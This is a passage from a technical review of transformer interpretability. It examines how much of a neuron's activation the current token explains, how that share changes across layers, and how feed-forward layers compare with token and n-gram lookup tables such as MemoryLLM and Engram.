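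The formula still holds, but the interpretation fails, because a positional neuron matches a position signal and its output is probably information for later layers to use. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a looser version of the key-value view, in which the key is any learned pattern and the value is whatever the neuron writes back to the stream. Positional neurons fit that version, but it predicts much less about what a neuron does.

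### When tokens cluster at the start of texts

A token table can give a positional neuron a substantial score if some tokens occur mainly at the start of texts. Suppose a neuron fires only at the first 20 positions, and in every text five of those positions hold tokens that appear nowhere else, such as parts of a fixed header. The token table correctly predicts that the neuron fires on the header tokens, so it explains about 25% of the variance in the neuron's firing, even though the neuron would fire just as reliably with other tokens in those positions.

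The start marker is the extreme case because it normally occurs only at the first position. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker, but the count alone can't show whether they detect the marker or the first position.

Moving the marker would show whether a particular neuron follows the marker or the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) did this for attention in three models by swapping the marker with the token at the sixteenth position. Heavy attention appeared at the marker's new position but also remained, to varying degrees, at the first position, so both the token and the position had an effect.

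For positions further into the text, one can run the model on random tokens to remove any link between token and position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) averaged the residual stream at each position over many texts and found that the averages traced a similar shape when the text was random. A positional neuron should also keep its pattern on random tokens, while a neuron that responds to headers should lose it. If neither test is practical, fitting token and position together shows how much each explains beyond the other.

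### Models with rotary position encoding

No one appears to have published a count of positional neurons in a model with rotary position encoding, which Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use. This method rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. It adds no position vector to the residual stream.

Position therefore seems to make up less of the stream in these models. Song and Zhong measured the size of the position component relative to the whole stream, after subtracting the overall average. The ratio was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the text, but 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) examined a model with both a position vector and rotary encoding. After the second layer, removing the position vector did no more damage than removing a random vector of the same size.

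The causal mask still provides information about position. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that in models with rotary encoding but no causal mask, a probe explained only 6% to 32% of the variance in absolute position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports clear position information in a version of TinyLlama that has both. Only about the first four positions had distinctive average vectors after the first layer, but all 2,048 did by the seventh. A feed-forward neuron in a middle layer could therefore respond to a position far into the text, although these averages don't show that any neuron does.

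The best neuron-level evidence concerns the first position. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found a neuron in LLaMA-2's first feed-forward layer whose gate perfectly separates the first token from later ones. Voita and colleagues' test would miss this neuron, because a neuron that fires at one position in 2,048 scores only 0.004.

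*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a neuron can work without a start marker. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens receive a mixture of vectors that partly cancel. In Llama 3.1 8B without the marker, the first attention layer's output had an average norm of 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 at 64 tokens. The early feed-forward layers amplify this difference, and after two blocks the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

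The marker may matter more than this suggests. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, replaced it with an uncommon token in Llama 3.2 1B, and the heavy attention to the first position largely vanished. Peng and colleagues had removed the marker from the same model, and the heavy attention was almost unchanged in the third block and later. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to test neurons both with and without the marker.

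Ruscio and colleagues also measured how much absolute position adds to a prediction of attention scores based on distance alone. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the effect was by far the largest at the first five positions. It fell by a factor of about four over the next seven and was small beyond the first 25. If feed-forward neurons follow the same pattern, a test over 2,048 positions will overlook most of the positional neurons in these models. Repeating the test on the first 50 positions would help, because a neuron that fires only at the first 10 would then score 0.50 instead of 0.031.

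## How the explained share changes from early to late layers

The current token probably explains a larger share of the variance in neuron activation in early layers than in late ones. The evidence comes from descriptions of the texts that activate neurons most, automatic explanations of neurons, and runs with the earlier text removed. Most of these methods don't measure the share of variance, so they are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. The influence of the last two or three tokens together may fall much less than that of the current token alone.

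### The texts that activate neurons most

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and calculated each neuron's activation at every position in the training text, one sentence at a time. For each neuron, a graduate student in natural language processing read the 25 sentence prefixes with the highest activations and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. Students labelled a pattern shallow if it was, for example, a recurring n-gram, and semantic if it was a recurring topic.

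The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the texts often shared their last word. Semantic patterns became more prominent in layers 10 to 16.

One neuron in layer 5 illustrates a shallow pattern. Of its 25 texts, 21 end in "press", including "The player is able to press" and "Groening told the press". The word is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, so the neuron seems to respond to the token regardless of its meaning. The other four texts end in "switched" (twice), "news" and "game".

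However, a neuron can have 25 such texts and still depend very little on the current token. The training text has over 100 million tokens, so the 25 texts represent fewer than one position in four million. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's mean activation is 6 on "press" and 0 on every other token. Context makes the activation vary around each mean in a bell curve with a variance of 1. If "press" makes up one token in 10,000, the 25 highest activations will almost certainly all fall on "press". But the current token explains only about 0.4% of the variance, because almost all of it arises at the other 99.99% of positions.

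A semantic label can also make a neuron seem less dependent on the current token than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that activate most strongly on the names of places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. An annotator would probably label these neurons by topic, since the texts that activate them end in different words. But a token table with high values for tokens such as "Toronto" and "Ontario" could explain much of their activation.

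The sample of ten neurons per layer is also small. If half the neurons in a layer were mainly shallow, the proportion in a sample of ten would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. This matters little for the contrast between the bottom and top of the network, but the true switch could be a few layers above or below layer 10. The analysis also processed one sentence at a time, which removed any influence from earlier sentences and may have made some neurons look more local than they are in ordinary use.

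Geva and colleagues also ran a larger test that required no human judgement. For each of 100 neurons per layer, they took the 50 texts that activated it most and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but this effect was weaker in upper layers.

Removing the last token of a text makes the token before it the current one. When "The player is able to press" becomes "The player is able to", a neuron that responds to "press" should stop activating, while one that responds to television as a topic should change much less. Removing the last token has a weaker effect in upper layers, which is good evidence that neurons there depend less on the current token, at least in the texts that activate them most.

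### Automatic explanations and token averages

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that most activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of the test texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

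Bills and colleagues compared these explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. They also had GPT-4 write explanations based on the top entries in that table. With enough text, the token share equals the square of the lookup table's correlation score. The comparison helped the team find neurons that depend on more than the current token, such as some that respond to similes.

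Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores are generally low and fall with depth. In layer 10 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, the average score was 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

The decline in explanation scores doesn't necessarily mean the token share falls. A lookup table could perfectly predict a neuron that always gives the same activation on fifty unrelated tokens, but a short explanation can't list them all. If such neurons are more common in later layers, scores will fall there even if activations depend on the current token as much as they do in earlier layers.

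A high explanation score can set a lower limit on the share of a neuron's variance that the current token explains. If GPT-4's predictions depend only on the current token, their squared correlation with the activation can't exceed that share, so a score of 0.8 would mean the token explains at least 64% of the variance in the test texts. But only about 1,700 of roughly 300,000 neurons reached 0.8, and some of their explanations may involve context.

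The choice of test texts also affects the scores. Bills and colleagues often scored explanations on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron. In the invented "press" example, the current token explains 0.4% of the variance in ordinary text. In a sample of ten 100-token texts, five of which contain "press" once with an activation of 9, it explains about 29%. The increase depends on how rare and how extreme the neuron's strong responses are, which can differ between layers. Scores from such mixtures could therefore change with depth even if the share in ordinary text stayed the same.

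A layer whose individual neurons score low may still contain many simple patterns. Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of layer-10 neurons whose joint activation GPT-4 could explain well. The combinations they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. They were selected for their scores, so they aren't representative of the layer, but they show that it contains patterns that single neurons don't isolate, as expected under superposition.

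### How reliable the best explanations are

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. They also collected sentences in which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the words that triggered it fitted the explanation.

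On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the words and phrases that made the neurons fire. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. In the test sentences, the neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The original scores missed such errors because each came from only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The token "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random texts, so the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

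A token table would not make this mistake, because it has separate entries for "2000" and "2001". The test is therefore strong evidence against relying on GPT-4's explanations, but weaker evidence about whether tokens predict the neurons. For example, a neuron that always fires on "Wednesday" and never on "Thursday" counts against its explanation, although a token table would predict both cases correctly.

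Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, which often produces small positive values. In the test, these count as much as the strongest activations, but they contribute little to the variance.

The scores could still be useful for comparing layers if better explanations consistently got higher scores. But among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy in the new test. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens correlations, so the scores may be more informative across the full range.

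In another test, Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt. For example, they changed the year in "The year after … is" and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found little or no evidence that the neurons affected predictions in the way the explanations implied.

### Removing the earlier text

Context truncation runs the model on only the last few tokens and needs neither annotators nor explanations. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied it to texts from the Pile. The team subtracted the average residual stream, then calculated the cosine similarity between the streams from the truncated and full texts.

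With five tokens of context, the similarity was highest in the early layers. It fell fairly gradually between layers 0 and 10, then roughly levelled off before rising again in the final layer. It was below 1 even in the early layers, so some information from more distant text already reaches them. With ten tokens, it was still usually not close to 1.

The team also tried keeping only the current token and a start marker, which gave a much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even after the first layer. A table of short n-grams could therefore do much better than a table of single tokens, even in early layers.

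Dooms and Wilhelm reached a more favourable conclusion about short contexts. Their three-token approximation of GPT-2 small generally held throughout the network. Cosine similarity with single-token runs was also very high at every layer of every model they tested, and the current token was often close to the best match among all single tokens.

The two results may not conflict, because a large component shared by the vectors can hide a decline in their similarity with depth. Suppose this component has length 3 and the rest of each vector has length 1. If the similarity between the remaining parts falls from 0.9 in an early layer to 0.5 in a late one, the similarity between the whole vectors falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, even though context has a much larger effect in the late layer. The comparison with the average removed is therefore more informative about changes with depth.

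The effect of context also depends on the type of token. When the Google DeepMind team kept ten tokens, the similarity after the first layer was very high for most alphabetic tokens, including fragments of words. It was notably lower for common words such as "and" and "the", and lower still for punctuation. The researchers suggest that a model has to assemble word fragments from nearby tokens before doing much else with them. A full stop or a common word needs less assembly, so the model can start adding information from distant text sooner.

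The result for common words is partly circular, because the team built its list by looking for tokens with unusually low similarity. If the pattern holds, the current token would explain less of the activation in ordinary text, where a large fraction of tokens are common words and punctuation.

### What a token table adds at different depths

Dooms and Wilhelm also measured how much a token table helps to reconstruct the residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders with and without a table that stores one vector per token. They then replaced the stream in Pythia 1.4B with each reconstruction and measured the percentage increase in the model's prediction loss:

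| Layer | Increase without token table | Increase with token table | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table avoided a smaller fraction of the damage in later layers, but the absolute reduction was about the same in each layer (3.1, 2.6 and 3.4 percentage points). The token still carried useful information in layer 20, but the autoencoder missed more of everything else. These autoencoders were trained only briefly, and in GPT-2 small the table's benefit did not visibly decline between layers 5 and 11.

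The features that autoencoders learn also shift from tokens towards short phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm observed that features in early layers responded most often to single tokens, while those in later layers responded most often to bigrams. In one autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 76% of the features could each be activated by a single token. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these features seemed more related to meaning.

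### From the residual stream to a neuron

Even when residual streams are very similar, the current token may not explain much of a neuron's activation if the neuron responds mainly to the small part of the stream that carries information about earlier text.

Even when a neuron's input is mostly token information, its firing threshold can make it more sensitive to context. Suppose the current token explains 90% of the variance in the pre-activation, and the token and context contributions are both normally distributed. If the neuron fires only when the pre-activation is at least two standard deviations above its mean, it fires at about 2.3% of positions, and the token explains only about 58% of the variance in whether it fires. When the neuron fires, the pre-activation is often only just above the threshold, so a small change in context would switch the neuron off.

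A moderate decline in the share the token explains in the residual stream can therefore become a steep decline in rarely firing neurons. If the token's share of the pre-activation variance fell from 90% to 60%, its share of the variance in firing would fall from 58% to about 22%. The effect is much weaker for neurons such as token detectors, whose pre-activation is far above the threshold on a few tokens and far below it on all others.

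### Why the current token's influence weakens

Attention is the most obvious cause, because each attention layer can add more information from earlier tokens to the residual stream.

A simple model shows how this could produce a steep decline followed by a gradual one. Suppose the token's embedding contributes a variance of 1 to the stream. Each block then adds 0.05 of variance that depends on the current token and 0.10 that depends on earlier text. If all these contributions are unrelated, the current token's share of the stream's variance after k blocks is

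(1 + 0.05k) / (1 + 0.15k)

This gives 71% after five blocks, 60% after ten, 50% after twenty and 43% after forty. The share falls toward one third, the token-dependent part of what each block adds. The numbers are invented, but the curve resembles the decline and plateau that the Google DeepMind team found. A neuron with random input weights would on average have about the same share in its pre-activation.

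Token detectors that subtract the current token's embedding lower the explained share further. If they removed half of the embedding's length, its variance would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the explained share after ten blocks would be 43% instead of 60%.

Many late neurons also seem to track the token that is likely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues examined how each GPT-2 neuron's output vector affects the scores of possible next tokens. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, become increasingly common. Near the end, many more neurons lower the scores of such a set. The pattern was very similar across five separately trained GPT-2 medium models and largely the same in five Pythia models.

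The account based on output vectors also fits the activations, which show when neurons fire. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that lower the scores of certain tokens fire far more often when the next token is one of them. Geva and colleagues compared the token each neuron promotes most with the token that followed the text that activated it most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate then rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

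The current token often predicts such a neuron's activation poorly. Suppose a neuron fires when the next token is likely to be a year, which happens after one in five occurrences of "in" and after no other token. The current token then explains about 20% of the variance in firing. Most of the remaining variance depends on the preceding words, which may suggest a date ("born in") or something else ("interested in").

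### What slows the decline

Predicting the next token often requires only a few preceding words. One layer-15 neuron that Geva and colleagues studied promotes the token "part" most strongly. The next word was "part" after 92% of the 50 texts that most activated the neuron, including one that ends in "owing in large". For that text, a bigram table with an entry for "in large" should predict the next word much better than a table of single tokens, since "large" can precede almost any noun.

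Another neuron, in layer 16, promotes "line" and responds to a text ending in "one ship of the". The current token, "the", gives almost no reason on its own to expect "line", but the trigram "ship of the" narrows the possibilities a lot. If many late neurons behave like these two, the share explained by the current token would fall with depth, while the share explained by trigrams would stay fairly high.

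This could also explain why the Google DeepMind team saw similarity rise in the final layer. The team suggests that middle layers gather information from distant text partly to help predict later tokens. By the final layer, the model has to predict only the next token, and nearby words are often enough for that. However, the team had expected the rise to span several layers and was surprised to see it only in the last.

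Neurons throughout the network respond to some properties that depend largely on the token itself. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to plurals, negation and verb forms, and these were not concentrated at any particular depth. A token such as "cats" is plural in almost any context, so a token table should predict a plural neuron well even in a late layer. The table would do worse for a neuron that responds to past participles, because "walked" can be a past participle or a simple past.

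*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small whose activation depends on the type of token. One responds to word fragments and is much less active on complete content words, while another fires on currencies, dates and names. Balogh identified 27 neurons with a recognisable role and found no clear individual meaning in the other 3,040 or so. The study did not find the same organisation in earlier layers, but it looked for groups of neurons that fire together, which is a different question from whether tokens predict a neuron's activation.

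The 3,040 neurons without a clear meaning may still depend on the current token. Also, a neuron that responds mostly to currencies may not fire reliably on "$".

The decline may differ in larger and newer models. Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores fall sharply as the explained model grows, which could mean that neurons in larger models depend more on context or only that they are harder to describe. Much of the evidence on depth comes from models with ReLU or GELU neurons. In gated neurons, the token share could fall with depth for the product but stay high for the gate.

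## Replacing feed-forward computation with a token or n-gram lookup

Even a small amount of variance that a token table leaves unexplained can matter a great deal for the model's predictions. Suppose a neuron fires only on "in", which makes up 2% of a text. Its activation is 11 when the preceding words make a year likely ("born in") and 9 when they don't ("interested in"), and both cases are equally common. A table that returns 10 for every "in" and 0 for every other token explains 99% of the variance. But if each unit of activation adds 2 to the logits of year tokens, the difference between 9 and 11 changes the odds of a year by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the table loses this difference.

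Conversely, a neuron's activation may vary with context in ways that no table captures, while its output vector barely changes the score of any token. Replacing the neuron with a table would then barely affect the model's predictions. Measuring how much of a neuron's useful activity a table captures therefore requires putting the table's values into the running model and seeing how much worse it predicts.

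### The replacement test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on one set of documents and calculate each neuron's mean activation for every token.
2. Run it on new documents. At each position, overwrite the chosen neurons' activations with their means for the current token, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
3. Measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.
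4. Repeat the run with each neuron fixed at its overall mean, and again with each fixed at zero.

A bigram version uses the mean for each bigram in step 2 and backs off to the single token when a bigram is too rare. The results below, for a whole layer, are invented:

| Activations in the layer | Loss | Damage avoided, relative to overall means | Damage avoided, relative to zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
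| Original | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Bigram means | 3.05 | 90% | 96% |
| Token means | 3.10 | 80% | 92% |
| Overall means | 3.50 | 0% | 58% |
| Zeros | 4.20 | | 0% |

Replacing activations with their overall means uses no information about the text, but it does 58% less damage than replacing them with zeros. The overall mean is therefore a better baseline for a token table, because a comparison only with zeros would include the benefit of using the mean in the benefit attributed to the token.

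The choice of baseline matters especially for GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the activations of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task, once with zeros and once with a mean. In Llama, Mistral and three other model families, whose mean activations are close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Mean replacement lowered performance by 7.88% on average for the selected units and by 5.82% for random units, so a test on selected neurons needs a control with randomly chosen ones.

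Researchers also calculate the mean in different ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a separate mean for each early position in a prompt, so its baseline already accounts for some of the effect of position. A token table could do worse than this baseline on a positional neuron even if it beats a single overall mean.

A table of mean activations can return values that the neuron never produces. If a neuron's activation on "in" is 0 or 4 equally often, the table returns 2, and later layers may respond badly to a value that did not occur in training. An alternative is to copy the activation from another random occurrence of "in". The copied values are realistic, but their average squared error is twice that of the mean. If both methods raise the loss substantially, unfamiliar values are probably not the main cause.

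For a whole layer, the test needs only one stored vector per token. The layer's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations, so replacing every activation with its mean for the current token is the same as replacing the layer's output with its mean for that token. In GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 tokens and a 768-dimensional residual stream, a table of these vectors holds about 39 million numbers, while the layer it replaces has about 4.7 million weights.

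Replacing neurons one at a time can overstate how well a lookup table works, because near-duplicate neurons may supply the missing information. Replacing a whole layer avoids this within the layer, though later layers may still compensate. When replacing several layers, it is best to recalculate the means for each layer after replacing the earlier ones, since those replacements change the layer's input.

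No one seems to have published a result of this test for GPT-2's first feed-forward layer. The result would be informative because attention has run only once by then and many of GPT-2's unigram neurons are in the first two layers. The closest published test is Dooms and Wilhelm's, but their token table helped to reconstruct the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of the attention layers.

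### Feed-forward layers that see only the token

Other evidence comes from models that use lookups from the start of training. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, changed every feed-forward layer of a Llama-style model so that it reads the current token's original embedding e instead of the residual stream. Attention still reads the stream h, and both outputs go back into it:

h ← h + attention(h) + feed-forward(norm(e))

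Each layer has its own weights and normalisation, so different layers can store different information about the same token. The current token explains 100% of the variance in every neuron, as it does in GPT-J's first block. After training, one can precompute and store each layer's output for all 128,256 tokens. For the largest version, with 24 layers and 2,048 entries in the stream, that makes 6.3 billion numbers, about five times the model's 1.2 billion parameters. The tables can stay outside the processor's fast memory until they are needed for a token.

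The team trained MemoryLLM and ordinary models on the same 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside the tables | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.2 | 32.2 |

MemoryLLM's perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages, was 12% higher than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. But MemoryLLM had lower perplexity than an ordinary model with slightly more parameters than MemoryLLM has outside its lookup tables.

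The lookups contribute a lot to the trained model. Halving their output in a version with about a billion parameters raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 24.3 to 53.7. Accuracy fell by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only 4% on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the lookups matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. The Winogrande result is weak evidence for this, because each question has two possible answers and the intact model got only 52% right, which is close to guessing and left little room for accuracy to fall.

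A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM gives some of the feed-forward parameters access to context again by moving them from the lookups into a linear map that reads the residual stream. With three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters moved, the model closely matched an ordinary one of the same total size, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the loss of context. The gap also narrowed as training went from 25 billion to 150 billion tokens.

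MemoryLLM's performance shows how much the rest of a network can compensate when feed-forward neurons depend only on the current token. It doesn't show that neurons in an ordinary model depend mostly on that token. An ordinary neuron can respond to the phrase "social security", which no neuron in MemoryLLM can do. But because the whole network is trained together, attention can learn to do what neurons would otherwise do. For example, an attention head at "security" can learn to attend strongly to "social" and add a vector that represents the phrase.

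The replacement test could separate the two questions. The loss immediately after replacing a trained layer with a table shows how much the model depended on that layer's response to context. If the loss falls again after further training with the table in place, the other layers have learned to do some of what the replaced layer did with context.

Jaiswal and colleagues also removed feed-forward layers one at a time. In MemoryLLM, removing a layer did notably less damage after the first few layers, while in the ordinary model, removing layers near either end of the network did the most damage. They attribute the ordinary model's pattern to disruption of the residual stream. The result would also be expected if late layers in ordinary models do more than look up the current token, since late token lookups seem to add little to those in earlier layers.

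### Token tables combined with context

*STEM* (2026), by Sadhukhan and colleagues, replaces only one of the two factors in a gated neuron. The gate still reads the normalised residual stream x, but a stored number u for the current token takes the place of the linear branch:

a = Swish(w_gate·x) · u(token)

If u is 2 for "weather", the activation is 5.7 when the gate's input is 3 and −0.14 when it is −4. The token sets the scale of the activation, and context determines whether the neuron is strongly active. Each layer that uses this design has its own table, with one number per token for each neuron. In Google's earlier Per-Layer Embeddings, a similar table feeds an extra block, and the model keeps the ordinary feed-forward layer.

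A STEM neuron can have a low token share even though half of its formula is a token lookup, because the gate may vary greatly between occurrences of the same token. Measuring the token share of the linear branch alone in an ordinary SwiGLU model would show how closely that model's neurons already resemble STEM's. If the share were near 100%, a table could replace the branch without retraining the model.

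*L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) extends the embedding table to layers inside the network, where the token alone determines which learned vectors a layer combines. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the ordinary feed-forward layers and adds token information at every layer. All layers share several tables, each storing one vector per token. At each layer, a small router uses the residual stream after attention to compute how to mix the token's vectors. The mix can include a vector of zeros, which lets a layer ignore the tables.

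The argument for TIDE starts from a limit on what ordinary feed-forward layers can do. If two tokens produce nearly identical inputs, a layer can't give them very different outputs unless it is extremely sensitive to small changes. Suppose the inputs differ by δ, the desired outputs differ by C, and the layer can magnify differences by at most a factor L. For at least one of the tokens, the error is then at least

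(C − Lδ) / 2

With C = 1, L = 4 and δ = 0.1, the error is at least 0.3, so an ordinary layer can't reproduce every possible token table. Jaiswal and colleagues found very small distances between the average vectors of pairs such as "their" and "there" in similar sentences, throughout most of a one-billion-parameter model. They measured these distances in the residual stream, but the feed-forward layer receives a normalised version. When the residual vectors are short, normalisation can increase a small distance between them, so the limit may be less restrictive in practice.

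After training on 200 billion tokens, a TIDE model with eight tables had a lower loss than the ordinary one-billion-parameter model on rare, intermediate and common tokens. The improvement shows that additional token information is useful at that scale, but not that the feed-forward layers had been supplying this information, because TIDE adds its tables to a complete model and therefore has more parameters.

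### Engram's tables of two- and three-token sequences

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, extended the lookup from tokens to short n-grams. Their module, Engram, works in four steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the bigram and trigram ending at the current position and passes each through eight hash functions. A hash function turns an n-gram into the number of a slot in a table. Unrelated n-grams sometimes share a slot, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
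3. It joins the retrieved vectors into one and calculates a gate between 0 and 1 from how well this vector matches the residual stream.
4. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate, blends in content from nearby positions, and adds the result to the stream.

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, where each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The ordinary model had 72 experts per layer, while the Engram model had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters saved for lookup tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on 262 billion tokens.

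The Engram model had a lower loss on held-out text (1.622 against 1.634). It also scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (60.4 against 57.4), and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9).

In smaller models, the team varied the share of inactive parameters (those a given token doesn't use) that went to n-gram tables rather than experts. Models performed best with 20% to 25% in tables, and a model with about 60% in tables still performed about as well as one with only experts. N-gram tables can therefore replace a large part of what experts store. But the router chose the same number of experts for each token in all of these models, so the amount of feed-forward computation at each position stayed the same.

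DeepSeek, where most of the team works, has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network that includes Engram and still has a mixture-of-experts layer in every block. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Engram tables are in blocks 2 and 15, cover sequences of up to four tokens, and take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files. Setting the tables to zero lowered accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, from about 52% to 16%. The answers were still well formed but had the wrong facts.

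In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, performance on TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge, fell to 29% of its original level. Performance on reading-comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text supplied, stayed at 81% to 93% of its original level. Both experiments set the tables' output to zero in a model that had trained with them, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input to later layers.

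### Do lookups relieve the early layers?

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models use their early layers to rebuild information that a table could supply at once. Their example, taken from an earlier experiment, is "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" represented a country. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, and by layer 6 Diana herself. A trigram table could in principle supply the meaning of "Princess of Wales" immediately.

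To check whether Engram shortens this process, the team converted the residual stream after each layer directly into next-token predictions. At every layer, these predictions were closer to the final prediction in Engram models than in ordinary ones, and the difference was largest in the early layers. The team also compared layers by which inputs they represented as similar. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model most closely resembled about layer 12 of the ordinary one.

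The second comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, such as people and places, where an n-gram table should help most. The first result could also arise because a stored vector can predict the next token directly. After "Alexander the", for example, the table could raise the score of "Great" even if every early neuron worked as before. A more direct test would be to count n-gram detectors, or calculate the share of variance that bigrams explain, in the early layers of both models. If the tables take over n-gram processing from those layers, both figures should be lower in the Engram model.

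If a table helps mainly by doing work that early layers would otherwise do, it should help less when placed late in the network. Cheng and colleagues placed a single lookup module at each layer in turn in a 12-layer model whose loss without tables was 1.808. Loss was lowest with the module at layer 2, at 1.770, and the benefit shrank in deeper layers. Dividing the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

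The Qwen Team did not find the same pattern. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports these results for n-gram tables of a fixed total size:

| Position of the table | Loss | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
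| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

Placing the table at layer 2 gave the highest benchmark average, but placing it at layer 25 lowered the loss just as much. A table at layer 25 can't take over n-gram work from the early layers, because they have already run, so that can't explain the benefit. The final design uses layer 2 partly because the computer can fetch the table entries while it calculates the first layer.

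Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found, in *FactorEngram*, that n-gram tables work well in the middle of the network. Their version of Engram lowered WikiText perplexity from 23.2 to 22.3 in a 340-million-parameter model. In a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity barely changed (15.57 without the tables and 15.60 with them).

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gives small gates to frequent n-grams and large gates to the rare ones in unusual names, which also complicates the idea that the tables take over common local patterns. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate they show was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model therefore seems to handle many common phrases without much help from the tables. However, Cheng and colleagues saw strong gates on some familiar phrases, such as "By the way",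 so gate size does not depend only on how rare an n-gram is.

The Qwen Team's results also suggest that a lower loss may not mean better benchmark scores. With the total number of parameters fixed, moving a quarter of them to n-gram tables reduced the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, much as Cheng and colleagues would predict, but did not clearly improve benchmark scores. Moving half of them gave a loss of 1.201, almost the same as with no tables. When the team instead added tables without removing experts, the loss kept falling as the tables grew, but many benchmark scores levelled off.

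### Why the lookups keep a contextual gate

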